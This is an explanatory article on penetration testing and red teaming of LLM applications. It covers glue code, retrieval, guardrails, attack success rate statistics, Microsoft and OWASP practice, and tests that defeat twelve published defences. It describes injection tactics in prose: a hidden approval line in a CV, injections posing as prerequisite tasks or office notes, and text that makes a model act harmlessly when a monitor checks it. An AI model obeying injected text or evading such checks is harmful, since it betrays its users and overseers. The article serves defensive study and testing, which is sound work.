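# Penetration testing of large language models and the software around them

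## Penetration testing and the parts of an LLM application

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a computer system. The owner and the testers agree on limits beforehand, and the testers then try to break in using the methods of a real attacker. The test ends with a report of weaknesses and a retest of the fixes. Organisations have commissioned such tests of their networks and websites for decades. Many of the systems now tested contain a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues.

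Most people use a language model through an LLM application, a product that surrounds the model with prompts, data, tools and code. The application's ordinary software, called glue code, assembles the model's input, chooses the model, fetches data and acts on the output. A penetration tester looks for weaknesses in all of these parts and in the connections between them. This work overlaps with red teaming, in which testers act as an adversary against a system or an organisation. AI red teaming also covers harmful output that involves no security breach, such as abuse written by a chatbot. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a separate manual on AI red teaming.

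### The phases of a test

Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) described penetration testing as security testing that mimics real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. Their guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, divides penetration testing into planning, discovery, attack and reporting.

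During planning, before any attack, the two sides settle the rules and goals, and management records its approval. The testers begin discovery by finding out which machines answer on the network, which services and versions they run, and sometimes the names of employees. They then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities and with their own experience. In the attack phase they try to exploit each suspected weakness, whereas a vulnerability scan reports only that a weakness may exist. A successful attack often gives the testers only a little access, but it lets them see parts of the system that they could not see from outside, so they go back to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and produces the written plan, the activity logs and a final report that describes the weaknesses, rates their risk and advises on repair.

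Retesting has no numbered phase in this scheme. Scarfone and colleagues treat it as part of the repair work and say that a test team can verify a fix only by performing a mirror copy of the original test. This is usually easy for conventional software. If a tester finds that a shop's search box passes typed commands straight to the database, the tester can type the same text after the repair and check whether the database still runs it. A mirror copy is much harder to produce for a language model, because the model can answer the same input differently from one run to the next.

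Testers also have limited time, while attackers can take as long as they like. For this reason, Scarfone and colleagues warn that testing alone does not give a comprehensive picture of an organisation's security.

### Rules of engagement and access

Planning produces a written agreement called the rules of engagement. The template in the NIST guide has entries for the people involved, the schedule, the places and machines from which the testers will work, the systems they may attack, and an "exclude list" of those they may not. It also covers permitted techniques, the conditions for halting the test if something breaks or a real attacker appears, and the handling of the test data, which would show an attacker the system's weak points. The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the agreement.

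An LLM application complicates some of these entries. The model often runs on another company's servers, so the application's owner cannot authorise every attack on it without that company's permission. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live product. It also recommends listing in the report whatever the testers left untried, because a gap in coverage is itself a finding.

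How much the testers know at the outset is a separate choice. White-box testers read the source code, black-box testers attack the running program without having seen the code, and grey-box testing combines the two. Scarfone and colleagues judged white-box testing the cheaper way to find defects in custom software, but it misses faults in the interfaces between components, of which an LLM application has many.

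"White-box" is ambiguous for LLM applications in a way that it isn't for other software. It can mean access to the glue code and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or access to the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). A tester can read glue code to see whether it checks a user's permissions. Nobody can read weights that way, but a tester who has them can calculate which changes to an input push the output towards a chosen goal. A grey-box test might provide the system prompt, the list of tools and an ordinary user account, but not the weights.

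### One question, from user to answer

Suppose an employee asks her company's internal assistant how many days of leave she has left and whether it can ask her manager for Friday off. She controls every word of that message. The glue code receives the message and takes her identity from her login, so nothing she types should be able to change that identity.

The message goes first to a guardrail, a filter or classifier separate from the main model that checks inputs or outputs. The glue code then blocks the message or lets it through, depending on the result. Only the user can influence the text at this point. But if the glue code checks only the user's message, any text added later never passes through the guardrail. Testers therefore need to send their attacks through the application's real interface, as the OWASP AI Exchange recommends, because attacks sent straight to the model bypass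 the guardrail and glue code that users' messages go through.

A router then selects which of several models will answer. Developers use routers largely to save money, by sending easy queries to a small model and hard ones to a large model. The glue code acts on the router's selection, which depends on the wording of the query, so the user has some influence over which model answers.

To find the company's leave policy, the assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a document store and places the results in the context window, the whole text that the model reads before it answers. The glue code has already collected the documents, cut them into chunks and stored each chunk's embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts of similar meaning. It now looks up the chunks nearest to the question and adds them to the context window. Retrieval lets many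 more people influence what the model reads, including anyone who can edit a wiki page, upload a file to a shared drive, comment on a support ticket or publish a web page that the company's crawler collects.

Retrieval also needs its own access control. The OWASP AI Exchange has testers query the search index directly with different users' credentials to see whether it returns chunks that the user is not allowed to read. If it does, the application fails the test even if the model does not use those chunks, because the data has already crossed the access boundary.

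Next, the glue code adds memory, which is text that the application saved in an earlier session and reuses in later ones, such as the manager's name or a preference for short answers. The user influenced this text in those earlier conversations. If the assistant saved it while summarising a document, whoever wrote the document may have influenced it too.

The model then receives all of this as a single text and produces its answer piece by piece. It cannot send an email itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs, and the glue code runs the tool. The glue code then adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. A tool that fetches a web page or an inbox therefore brings text from strangers into the context window.

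Permission checks belong at this step, in code. Other text in the model's input can override a rule that exists only in the system prompt (such as "never email anyone outside the company"), and the OWASP AI Exchange considers such a rule unenforced against an attacker who can inject instructions. In its test for enforcement, the tester writes forged tool requests by hand and sends them to the access-control layer, without using the model, to see which ones go through.

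Finally, the glue code may check the model's output with another guardrail before displaying it. If the chat window renders links, images or HTML as live elements, the output can make the employee's browser take actions, and everyone who influenced the context window has some influence over those actions.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Web developers solved a similar problem long ago. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type SQL commands and the database will execute them. This attack is called SQL injection. Developers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the visitor's text and sends the text itself separately. The database determines the command's structure without using that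 text, so it treats the text only as a value to look up.

A language model has no separate channel of this kind. In December 2025, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals against comparing the two attacks. His reason is that a model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the tokens so far. Developers can mark some passages as data, train the model to give priority to others, or try to detect attacks, but these measures all add a distinction between data and instructions to a technology that has none internally. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

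Role tags are the closest thing to a boundary between the passages of text a model reads. Glue code uses them to label each passage as system prompt, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning, and developers train models to give these roles different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect the way a model internally represents text. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed identical web text under five different tags, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct tags and 83% with every tag removed. Writing style outweighed the tags when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, as the same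 passages still scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

That case study used one conversation and one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the success rate rose with role confusion, from 2% where the classifier measured the least to 70% where it measured the most.

In the same experiments, most models followed a plain instruction hidden in a web page in only 0 to 2% of attempts, though gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. Ye and colleagues argue that this resistance comes mostly from familiarity with known attacks and will not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Either way, the developer has to manage a failure rate, whereas a parameterised query guarantees protection against SQL injection.

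David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He argues that since nobody can rule out the trick, the design should limit what it can achieve. He passes on the rule of thumb that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, a model that reads email from strangers would have access only to tools the company would give to strangers.

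### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison (2024), the software developer who popularized the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from "jailbreaking", though people often use the two as synonyms. By his definitions, which the web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model itself. An attack counts as prompt injection only if it exploits the joining of a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text.

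A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output it should refuse under its training or policy. For example, a model that refuses to write an insult might write it when a user asks for it as a character's line in a comedy.

Prompt injection is input that overrides the application's intended instructions. It is direct when the user types it. For example, a translation service instructs its model to translate everything in the text box into French, and a user enters a request for a poem about the sea. If the model writes the poem instead of translating the request, the injection has worked, even though writing a poem breaks no safety rule.

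Indirect prompt injection arrives inside a document, web page or email. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job's requirements. One applicant has hidden a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so. The recruiter typed nothing unusual and may never find out about the hidden text.

Whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection is still disputed. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that both OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. This is partly justified, since both work through crafted input and one message can do both. The distinction is still useful to testers because it affects who is at risk and who can fix the problem. In a jailbreak,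 the user is the attacker, and the fix lies mainly in the model's training and the guardrails. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the damage depends on which tools and data the application's glue code lets the model reach.

### Why one failed attempt proves little

Most classical exploits work consistently or not at all, although there are exceptions, such as attacks that depend on split-second timing. A tester who enters the same text in the same vulnerable search box will normally get the same result. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The model can therefore refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth.

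Testers express this as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that reach their goal under stated conditions. The conditions include the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and judges make mistakes of their own. They also include the number of tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

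1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, one refusal is only weak evidence that the system is secure. In fifty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that reported ASRs generally give the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that worked, and that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. In one comparison of two jailbreak methods, the scores were 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses for each harmful request and submitted the most promising, while the other had drawn one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 draws produce at least one success about 98% of the time. The two scores therefore measured different things, and Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing them to comparing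 two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested repetition without any attack, putting 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. When each request was made once, none of the three judges counted any answer as a success. When each was made 100 times at an ordinary temperature, the model produced at least one success for half of the requests according to a model acting as judge, and for about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. The model is too old for these results to indicate much about the rates to expect today, but they show that a model can refuse a request and still have a small chance of complying each time it is asked.

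The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same throughout. Both assumptions fail in ordinary testing, so the result can be too high or too low.

Repeating a prompt doesn't help an attacker if the application runs with randomness switched off or reuses its first stored answer, because all fifty attempts then get the same result. Attempts within a single conversation are not independent either, since earlier refusals stay in the context window and may affect later answers. An attacker who studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt raises p, so the formula understates the danger. A defender who watches for failed tool calls, which David C recommends as an early sign of someone refining an attack, may stop the attempts early.

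A subtler error comes from averaging over requests with different chances of success. If half the requests in a test set succeed on 4% of attempts and the other half never do, the average p is 2%, and the formula predicts that 50 attempts each will break 64% of the requests. The true figure is about 44%, because half the requests can't be broken. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats attempts as independent only for a given request and lets p vary between requests, following a fitted Beta distribution. In this model, the share of unbroken requests shrinks roughly as N^(−α) after N attempts, which is slower than the exponential decline a single fixed p would produce. A small α means that many requests have a success chance close to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, the model predicted the ASR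 at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

Feng and colleagues also found that a ranking of attack methods based on single attempts can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

A single success, by contrast, proves that the route exists, whatever its probability. This asymmetry matters most when retesting after a repair. Suppose an attack worked once in 50 attempts before the repair and never in 50 attempts afterwards. If the repair did nothing and p is still 2%, there is a 36% chance that all 50 attempts would fail anyway. The tester would need 149 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

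## Microsoft's tests of 100 AI products and how an engagement is run

In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published an account of its work on more than 100 generative AI products. Microsoft founded the team in 2018, and at first it looked mainly for conventional security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations on generative AI. About a quarter of the products were standalone models, and the rest were assistants, plug-ins and other applications built around a model.

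### How the team describes an attack

The team records every attack in the same format. The testers name the system and describe the actor, meaning the person they are imitating. They then list the actor's tactics, techniques and procedures, which run from the general aim of each stage down to the exact steps. They take the names of techniques from MITRE ATLAS and from MITRE ATT&CK, its older counterpart for conventional systems. Finally, they record the weakness that made the attack possible and the attack's impact, such as stolen data or harmful output.

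Distinguishing a weakness from its impact helps in choosing a repair. Two attacks can both leak customer records, but one may need a new permission check and the other a change to the model's training.

The actor does not have to be hostile, whereas a classical penetration test always imitates an attacker. In one operation, the testers played an ordinary user of an image generator. They asked for pictures of a secretary and a boss without specifying gender, to see which gender the model gave to each. The team used the same format for this test as for a break-in.

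### A harmful request written on a picture

Another operation tested a vision language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The testers played a hostile user who wanted help with illegal activities. The model usually refused requests they typed, but it often complied when they put malicious instructions on an image instead.

The model's safety training was the control that failed, and the team recorded it as insufficient. Developers train a model to refuse using examples of harmful requests, but a refusal learned from typed text does not automatically carry over to the same words in an image. The attack is a jailbreak by Willison's definitions.

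A repair has to cover the image input. Developers could train the model further on pictures that contain text, or add a guardrail that reads the text in a picture before the model does. The retest has to compare the attack's success rate before and after the repair, because the unrepaired model sometimes refused too.

### A forged request in a video application

The team found a very different flaw, a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in an application that used generative AI to process videos. Security professionals have known about SSRFs for many years.

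A company's servers usually sit on an internal network, behind a firewall that blocks most requests from the internet. The servers can send requests to one another, and some answer any request from inside the network without requiring a password. Suppose one server makes previews of web links by fetching whatever address a user submits. An outsider who can't reach the company's payroll server directly can submit its internal address as a link, and the preview server will make the request. The payroll server answers because the request comes from inside the network, and the preview may show the outsider the answer. The preview server has become a confused deputy, much like a language model that follows a stranger's instructions.

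In the video application, the attacker could supply the address inside an uploaded file. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, an open-source program for converting video. Some video files are text playlists of the addresses where the pieces of the video are stored, and FFmpeg fetches the pieces from those addresses. The testers scanned the application to find which services it used, uploaded a malicious playlist and watched the responses for details of internal resources. A real attacker could have reached internal systems this way and gained further privileges.

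The attack worked because the old version of FFmpeg did not restrict the addresses properly and the machine that ran it could reach the internal network. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources. Isolation also limits the damage from any undiscovered flaw in FFmpeg. Testers can check the repair by repeating the original test exactly, as Scarfone and colleagues call for. They upload the same file again and see whether any request goes out. The model's randomness doesn't affect the result, because the model plays no part in the attack.

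### The team's lessons

One of the eight lessons Microsoft's team drew from its operations is that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones. The existing risks include outdated components like FFmpeg, poor error handling, and missing checks on inputs and outputs. The main new risk is indirect prompt injection. The team advises developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, which fits David C's advice to limit what an attacker can achieve by tricking the model.

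The picture attack also illustrates the lesson that attackers don't need to compute gradients, which are calculated from a model's weights and guide changes to an input. Much academic research on attacks relies on gradients, but real attackers more often reword a prompt by hand or target a weaker part of the system.

The team also advises testers to start by considering what a system can do and where people will use it. Instructions hidden in a scrambled message don't affect a small model that cannot decode it, but a larger model may decode and follow them. A model used to summarise patient records can do harm that the same model could not do in a creative-writing tool.

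For the same reason, the team distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models on known harms. Red teamers look for harms that no benchmark covers yet, and they need human judgement to recognise them. The team found that language models can judge whether an answer contains hate speech but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. Testers studying a chatbot's replies to a user in distress also need some understanding of how that person would take them.

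The last lesson is that nobody will ever finish securing AI systems. The team recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

### OWASP's eight phases

Microsoft's account describes one company's practice, while OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out a general method in eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the contents of each phase when OWASP released a draft for comment in July. The eight phases cover the same activities as the four in the NIST guide, but in more detail and with additions for AI.

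Planning still produces objectives, a team and rules of engagement. OWASP's earlier handbook, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), adds entries that a network test would rarely need, such as restrictions on content and a list of sensitive topics. It also advises the parties to agree in advance on a threshold that separates a security problem from the model's normal variation. The team needs people with a background in social science and ethics as well as security.

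During reconnaissance, classical testers identify a server's software from its responses. According to NeuralTrust, testers of an LLM application similarly infer the model family from how the model refuses unsafe requests. They can then start with jailbreaks that have worked on that family before.

The attack surface is every point at which someone can reach or influence the system. The NIST guide treats finding these points as part of discovery, while the manual makes it a separate phase. Testers map the data flows, guardrails and trust boundaries, then compare the map with catalogues of known threats to produce a test plan. The map of an LLM application has to include people who never log in, such as people who write the documents that the application retrieves.

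Exploitation is the attack itself. The manual adds jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoned training data or document stores, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it many times. It also covers attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. In the guide from Japan AISI, Japan's AI safety institute, testers first try individual prompts, then develop them into attack procedures, and finally attack the whole system.

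In the persistence phase, testers check whether they can corrupt an agent's memory or tools so that the attack outlasts a single chat session, much as an intruder in a classical test might create a hidden user account to keep access. They also try to make the system take actions it should not be able to take.

During impact assessment, the testers work out which data the attack exposed, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is. A classical penetration test does this too, but for a language model the severity scale also has to cover harm that happens without a break-in. OWASP's guide suggests rating an immediate risk to safety or security as "critical" and significant ethical or operational effects as "high".

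For the reporting phase, the draft manual lists recall, false-positive rate and pass@k in addition to the attack success rate. For a guardrail, recall is the share of real attacks it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Both are needed because a guardrail that blocks every message has perfect recall but is useless. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, as calculated in the previous section.

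Remediation is a separate phase, unlike in the NIST guide. For each confirmed attack, the testers supply a way to detect it, such as a rule, and add the attack to a regression set, a saved collection of past attacks that developers rerun whenever the system changes. In conventional software, these reruns mostly guard against a programmer undoing an old fix. An LLM application needs them even when its own programmers have changed nothing, because the model's supplier may have replaced the model.

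### What a finding has to record

A finding is the report's entry for one weakness. Under OWASP's guide, it should include the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and specific recommendations for fixing the weakness. For the flaw in the video application, the test case could be little more than one file and the FFmpeg version number. The picture attack needs a fuller record, because a developer who receives only the picture might submit it once, get a refusal and conclude that the testers were wrong.

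The record starts with the exact version of the model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for planning and reporting such tests, including which model version was tested, with any fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), and which guardrails were already in place. The product's name is not enough, because a provider can change the model behind it. Once the provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test on it, so the saved record is the only evidence left.

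The testers should next save the settings, including the temperature, the system prompt, the available tools and the permissions of the test account. If the application retrieves documents, they should also save the state of the document store, because one new page can push a malicious page out of the search results.

The finding should also contain the full conversation, including text that the user never sees. OWASP's guide recommends giving each conversation an identifier so that testers can follow an attack through every turn. It also recommends keeping permanent logs of the prompt at every stage, including before and after retrieval and after any automatic rewriting. Without these logs, a developer cannot tell whether the attack text came from the user, a document or the application's memory.

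Finally, the testers record the number of attempts, the number of successes and the judge's criterion. Four successes in 50 attempts give a rate of 8%, but with so few attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. If the developers' test gives 4%, the two results don't conflict.

The rule for when to stop testing also affects the estimated success rate. In an example from OWASP's guide, a prompt succeeds after 15 attempts, and testers should flag it as a potential vulnerability. Flagging it is sensible, but one in 15 is a poor estimate of the success rate if the testers stopped because the prompt had worked. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and many testers each repeat it until it works, then report one divided by their number of attempts. Their reports will average about 8%, four times the true rate, because a few testers will succeed almost at once and report very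 high rates. Testers avoid this error if they choose the number of attempts beforehand.

### What PyRIT and garak automate

Repeating hundreds of attacks dozens of times each is best automated. Two of the best-known open-source tools for this are garak and PyRIT.

The paper *garak* (2024) compares the garak tool with Nmap, a program that finds machines and services on a network by sending messages and analysing the replies. In garak, components called generators connect to the system under test, probes send it prompts, and detectors examine the answers for signs of failure. Buffs alter the prompts before they reach the system, for example by rephrasing them. A harness decides which probes to run and passes the answers to the right detectors.

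PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI red team. As of December 2026, *PyRIT* offers repeatable command-line scans, a graphical interface for manual testing and components that programmers can use to build their own attacks. It can adapt an attack over several turns. It can also operate a web browser, so testers can attack a complete application through its user interface. Microsoft (2025) has built PyRIT into the AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry, its platform for AI applications.

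With either tool, people must still decide what would count as harm in a particular business. When Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, it said automation could take over routine tasks and point out risky areas that need more attention. It added that automation is necessary for scale but does not replace manual probing. People still choose the goals, supply knowledge of the setting and follow up odd results that no detector was designed to flag.

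They also have to review the results for false positives and false negatives because, according to OWASP's guide, automated tools vary widely in how well they judge whether an attack succeeded. The guide warns against reading too much into a pass or a failure. A model that passes may still fail a test that the tool doesn't include, and a failure may result from prompts written for a different kind of model.

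Newer systems take over part of the merely laborious work that human testers still do. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that receives a goal in ordinary language, builds the attacks, runs them and writes the report, whereas a garak user has to configure and run the tool. Its authors offer the agent through the security company Dreadnode, so they have an interest in the comparison. Even a fully automatic prompt tester would cover only part of an engagement. Microsoft's testers, for example, found the FFmpeg flaw through ordinary penetration testing, by scanning the application's services and uploading a crafted file.

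### Whether classical testing transfers

Some practitioners think penetration testing is the wrong model for this work. In *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, the proposal for OWASP's project on AI red teaming, Sankar and Dunn called the work "predominantly a de-risking activity; not pen testing". They reasoned that a conventional program accepts a limited set of commands, whereas people can write anything to a language model, so testers have to infer what the system knows from its answers.

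Variation in a model's output also makes testing harder. A classical tester either obtains the administrator's password or doesn't. OWASP's guide describes the difficulty of distinguishing an attacker's effect from ordinary error when a model is right a little over 90% of the time. It recommends using statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring instead of searching for a single breach.

These arguments apply to the model, but much of an LLM application is ordinary software. Microsoft's testers found the SSRF flaw with ordinary methods and could confirm it without statistics. Researchers presented attacks on Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. According to OWASP's guide, most of those attacks exploited weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. The guide adds that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation that has not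 established secure software development.

Microsoft's team chose its case studies as illustrations and did not publish a count of findings by type, so readers can't tell from its account how common such flaws are. The account does show that a test confined to prompts can miss a serious route into the system. The summary of the team's scope in Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* still lists classic security first, followed by harms specific to AI.

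Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) that AI red teams concentrate on individual models and neglect the systems, users and organisations around them. They say these teams should adopt the testing and reporting methods that cybersecurity has developed over decades. But they do not think penetration testing is enough, and they want red teamers to start before anything is built, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) describes AI red teaming in its subtitle as a "domain-specific evolution" of cybersecurity red teaming.

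Most of the disagreement disappears if testers treat the parts of an application separately. Classical methods work unchanged on the glue code, where a permission check either holds or fails. The phases of a classical test also make sense for the model, but testers have to measure how often an attack succeeds instead of recording a single pass or fail. Indirect prompt injection needs both approaches, because the model follows the malicious text only some of the time and the code determines what happens when it does.

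### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues applied the term "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them, to AI red teaming. They studied six exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to organise it or how to report it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times without specifying which flaws it should find or what should happen to the results.

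The organisers published examples of harmful output in only three of the six cases. One released its full set of 38,961 attacks, and the other two released a selection. In some exercises, crowdworkers had little time and kept returning to topics where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested even when many attacks succeeded.

Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming effectively internally, but they criticize the habit of presenting it, under a vague public definition, as the answer to every risk. Microsoft's team also rejects that idea, since it regards the work of securing AI systems as never complete.

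OWASP's two handbooks address part of the criticism by specifying phases, success criteria and what a finding should contain. They do not require companies to publish anything, so outsiders may still be unable to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

Majumdar and colleagues suggest judging whether a test is theater by what happens afterwards. An organisation should track each problem, rank it by risk, repair it and verify that the repair has not caused new problems. If it does not, they consider the exercise performative. Microsoft's account of the video application includes the weakness and both parts of the repair, which suggests that the test was more than theater. But the account is the company's own, and it gives no figures for how many of the team's other findings led to a repair or passed a retest.

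## Twelve defences tested against adaptive attackers

A retest that repeats the original attack shows only whether the repair stops that attack. A real attacker who is blocked will change the attack and try again. An attack adjusted to a particular model or defence is called adaptive. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to retest twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

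### The defences and the test

Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on that request. RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.

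Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign rely on training. Their developers generated attacks and trained the model to resist them, hoping it would also resist attacks that were not in the training data. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection.

Four more defences are guardrails: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Model Armor is proprietary. The others are small language models trained to tell known attacks from harmless text.

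Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a separate model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model does not repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the application twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the untrusted text, because the second run did not include the user's request.

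Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation where they could. They tested the jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and most of the injection defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads messages and files that may contain planted instructions. The tests differ too much to rank the defences. The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century.

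### Propose, score, select, update

Successful automated attacks on language models repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the target's response to each one, selects the most promising candidates and updates how it produces new ones. A test with a fixed list of attacks performs only the first two steps, once each.

The score has to show partial progress. If it records only success or failure, the attacker can't tell which failed attempts came closer and has to guess until something works. Many attacks therefore use a second model, called a judge, to grade each response. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to grade harm from 0 to 5, so that a partly harmful answer could guide the next attempt.

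An automated attack can optimise for the wrong thing if its score is a poor measure of success. Against StruQ, one attack began repeating a phrase many times. This scored well because language models tend to echo repetition, but it showed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out such successes.

Gradient methods carry out the loop using calculus, which requires the target's weights. They calculate how changing the numbers that represent each token would affect the chance of the wanted answer, then substitute the real tokens nearest to the best change. Real tokens rarely match that change exactly, which makes the method brittle. The best-known version, GCG, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a suffix of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

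An attacker without the target's weights can develop an attack on a model whose weights are public and then try it on the target. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 such models. Jailbreaks transferred more reliably if they worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary text similarly. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took 40 attacks developed on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and ran them unchanged on other models. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5 and on Gemini 3 Flash, but only 15% and 17.5% of the time on two Claude models.

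In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes a candidate prompt, receives the target's response and a score, and tries again. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each task and adjusted the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring candidates more likely. The method can work from the target's answers alone, but in these experiments the score also used the probability that the target assigned to the text the attacker wanted, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot see.

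The search attack uses a language model to write new attempts, without changing any model's weights. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in these tests, is given a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and writes eight new variants. A critic model grades the results from 1 to 10, and the program keeps a varied pool of good candidates so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. An attacker only needs to be able to send inputs and read responses, although the researchers also gave the search each guardrail's confidence score.

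Human testers use their own judgement to carry out the four steps. They need no special access either, and they can drop an approach when they think of a better one.

### How the defences failed

Prompt sandwiching failed because the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not expose them. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both prompt sandwiching and Spotlighting, and the reinforcement learning attack reached 98% against RPO.

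The trained defences had learned to resist particular attacks. MetaSecAlign allowed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. Most of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated text from the system itself. A partial remedy comes from research on image classifiers, where training gives real protection if developers search for new attacks throughout the training, but only against the types of attack they search for.

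The search attack produced text that resembled routine office notes to get past the guardrails. A detector strict enough to flag such notes would also block a lot of harmless text. The attack evaded Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor at least 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time.

The secrets did not help much. The attack on Data Sentinel redefined the task in terms that the detector did not flag as a diversion, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. Against MELON, the search attack reached a 76% success rate without knowledge of the defence, because some candidates happened to work only in the first run. Once the attacking model had a description of MELON, it wrote injections that told the target model to behave harmlessly when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

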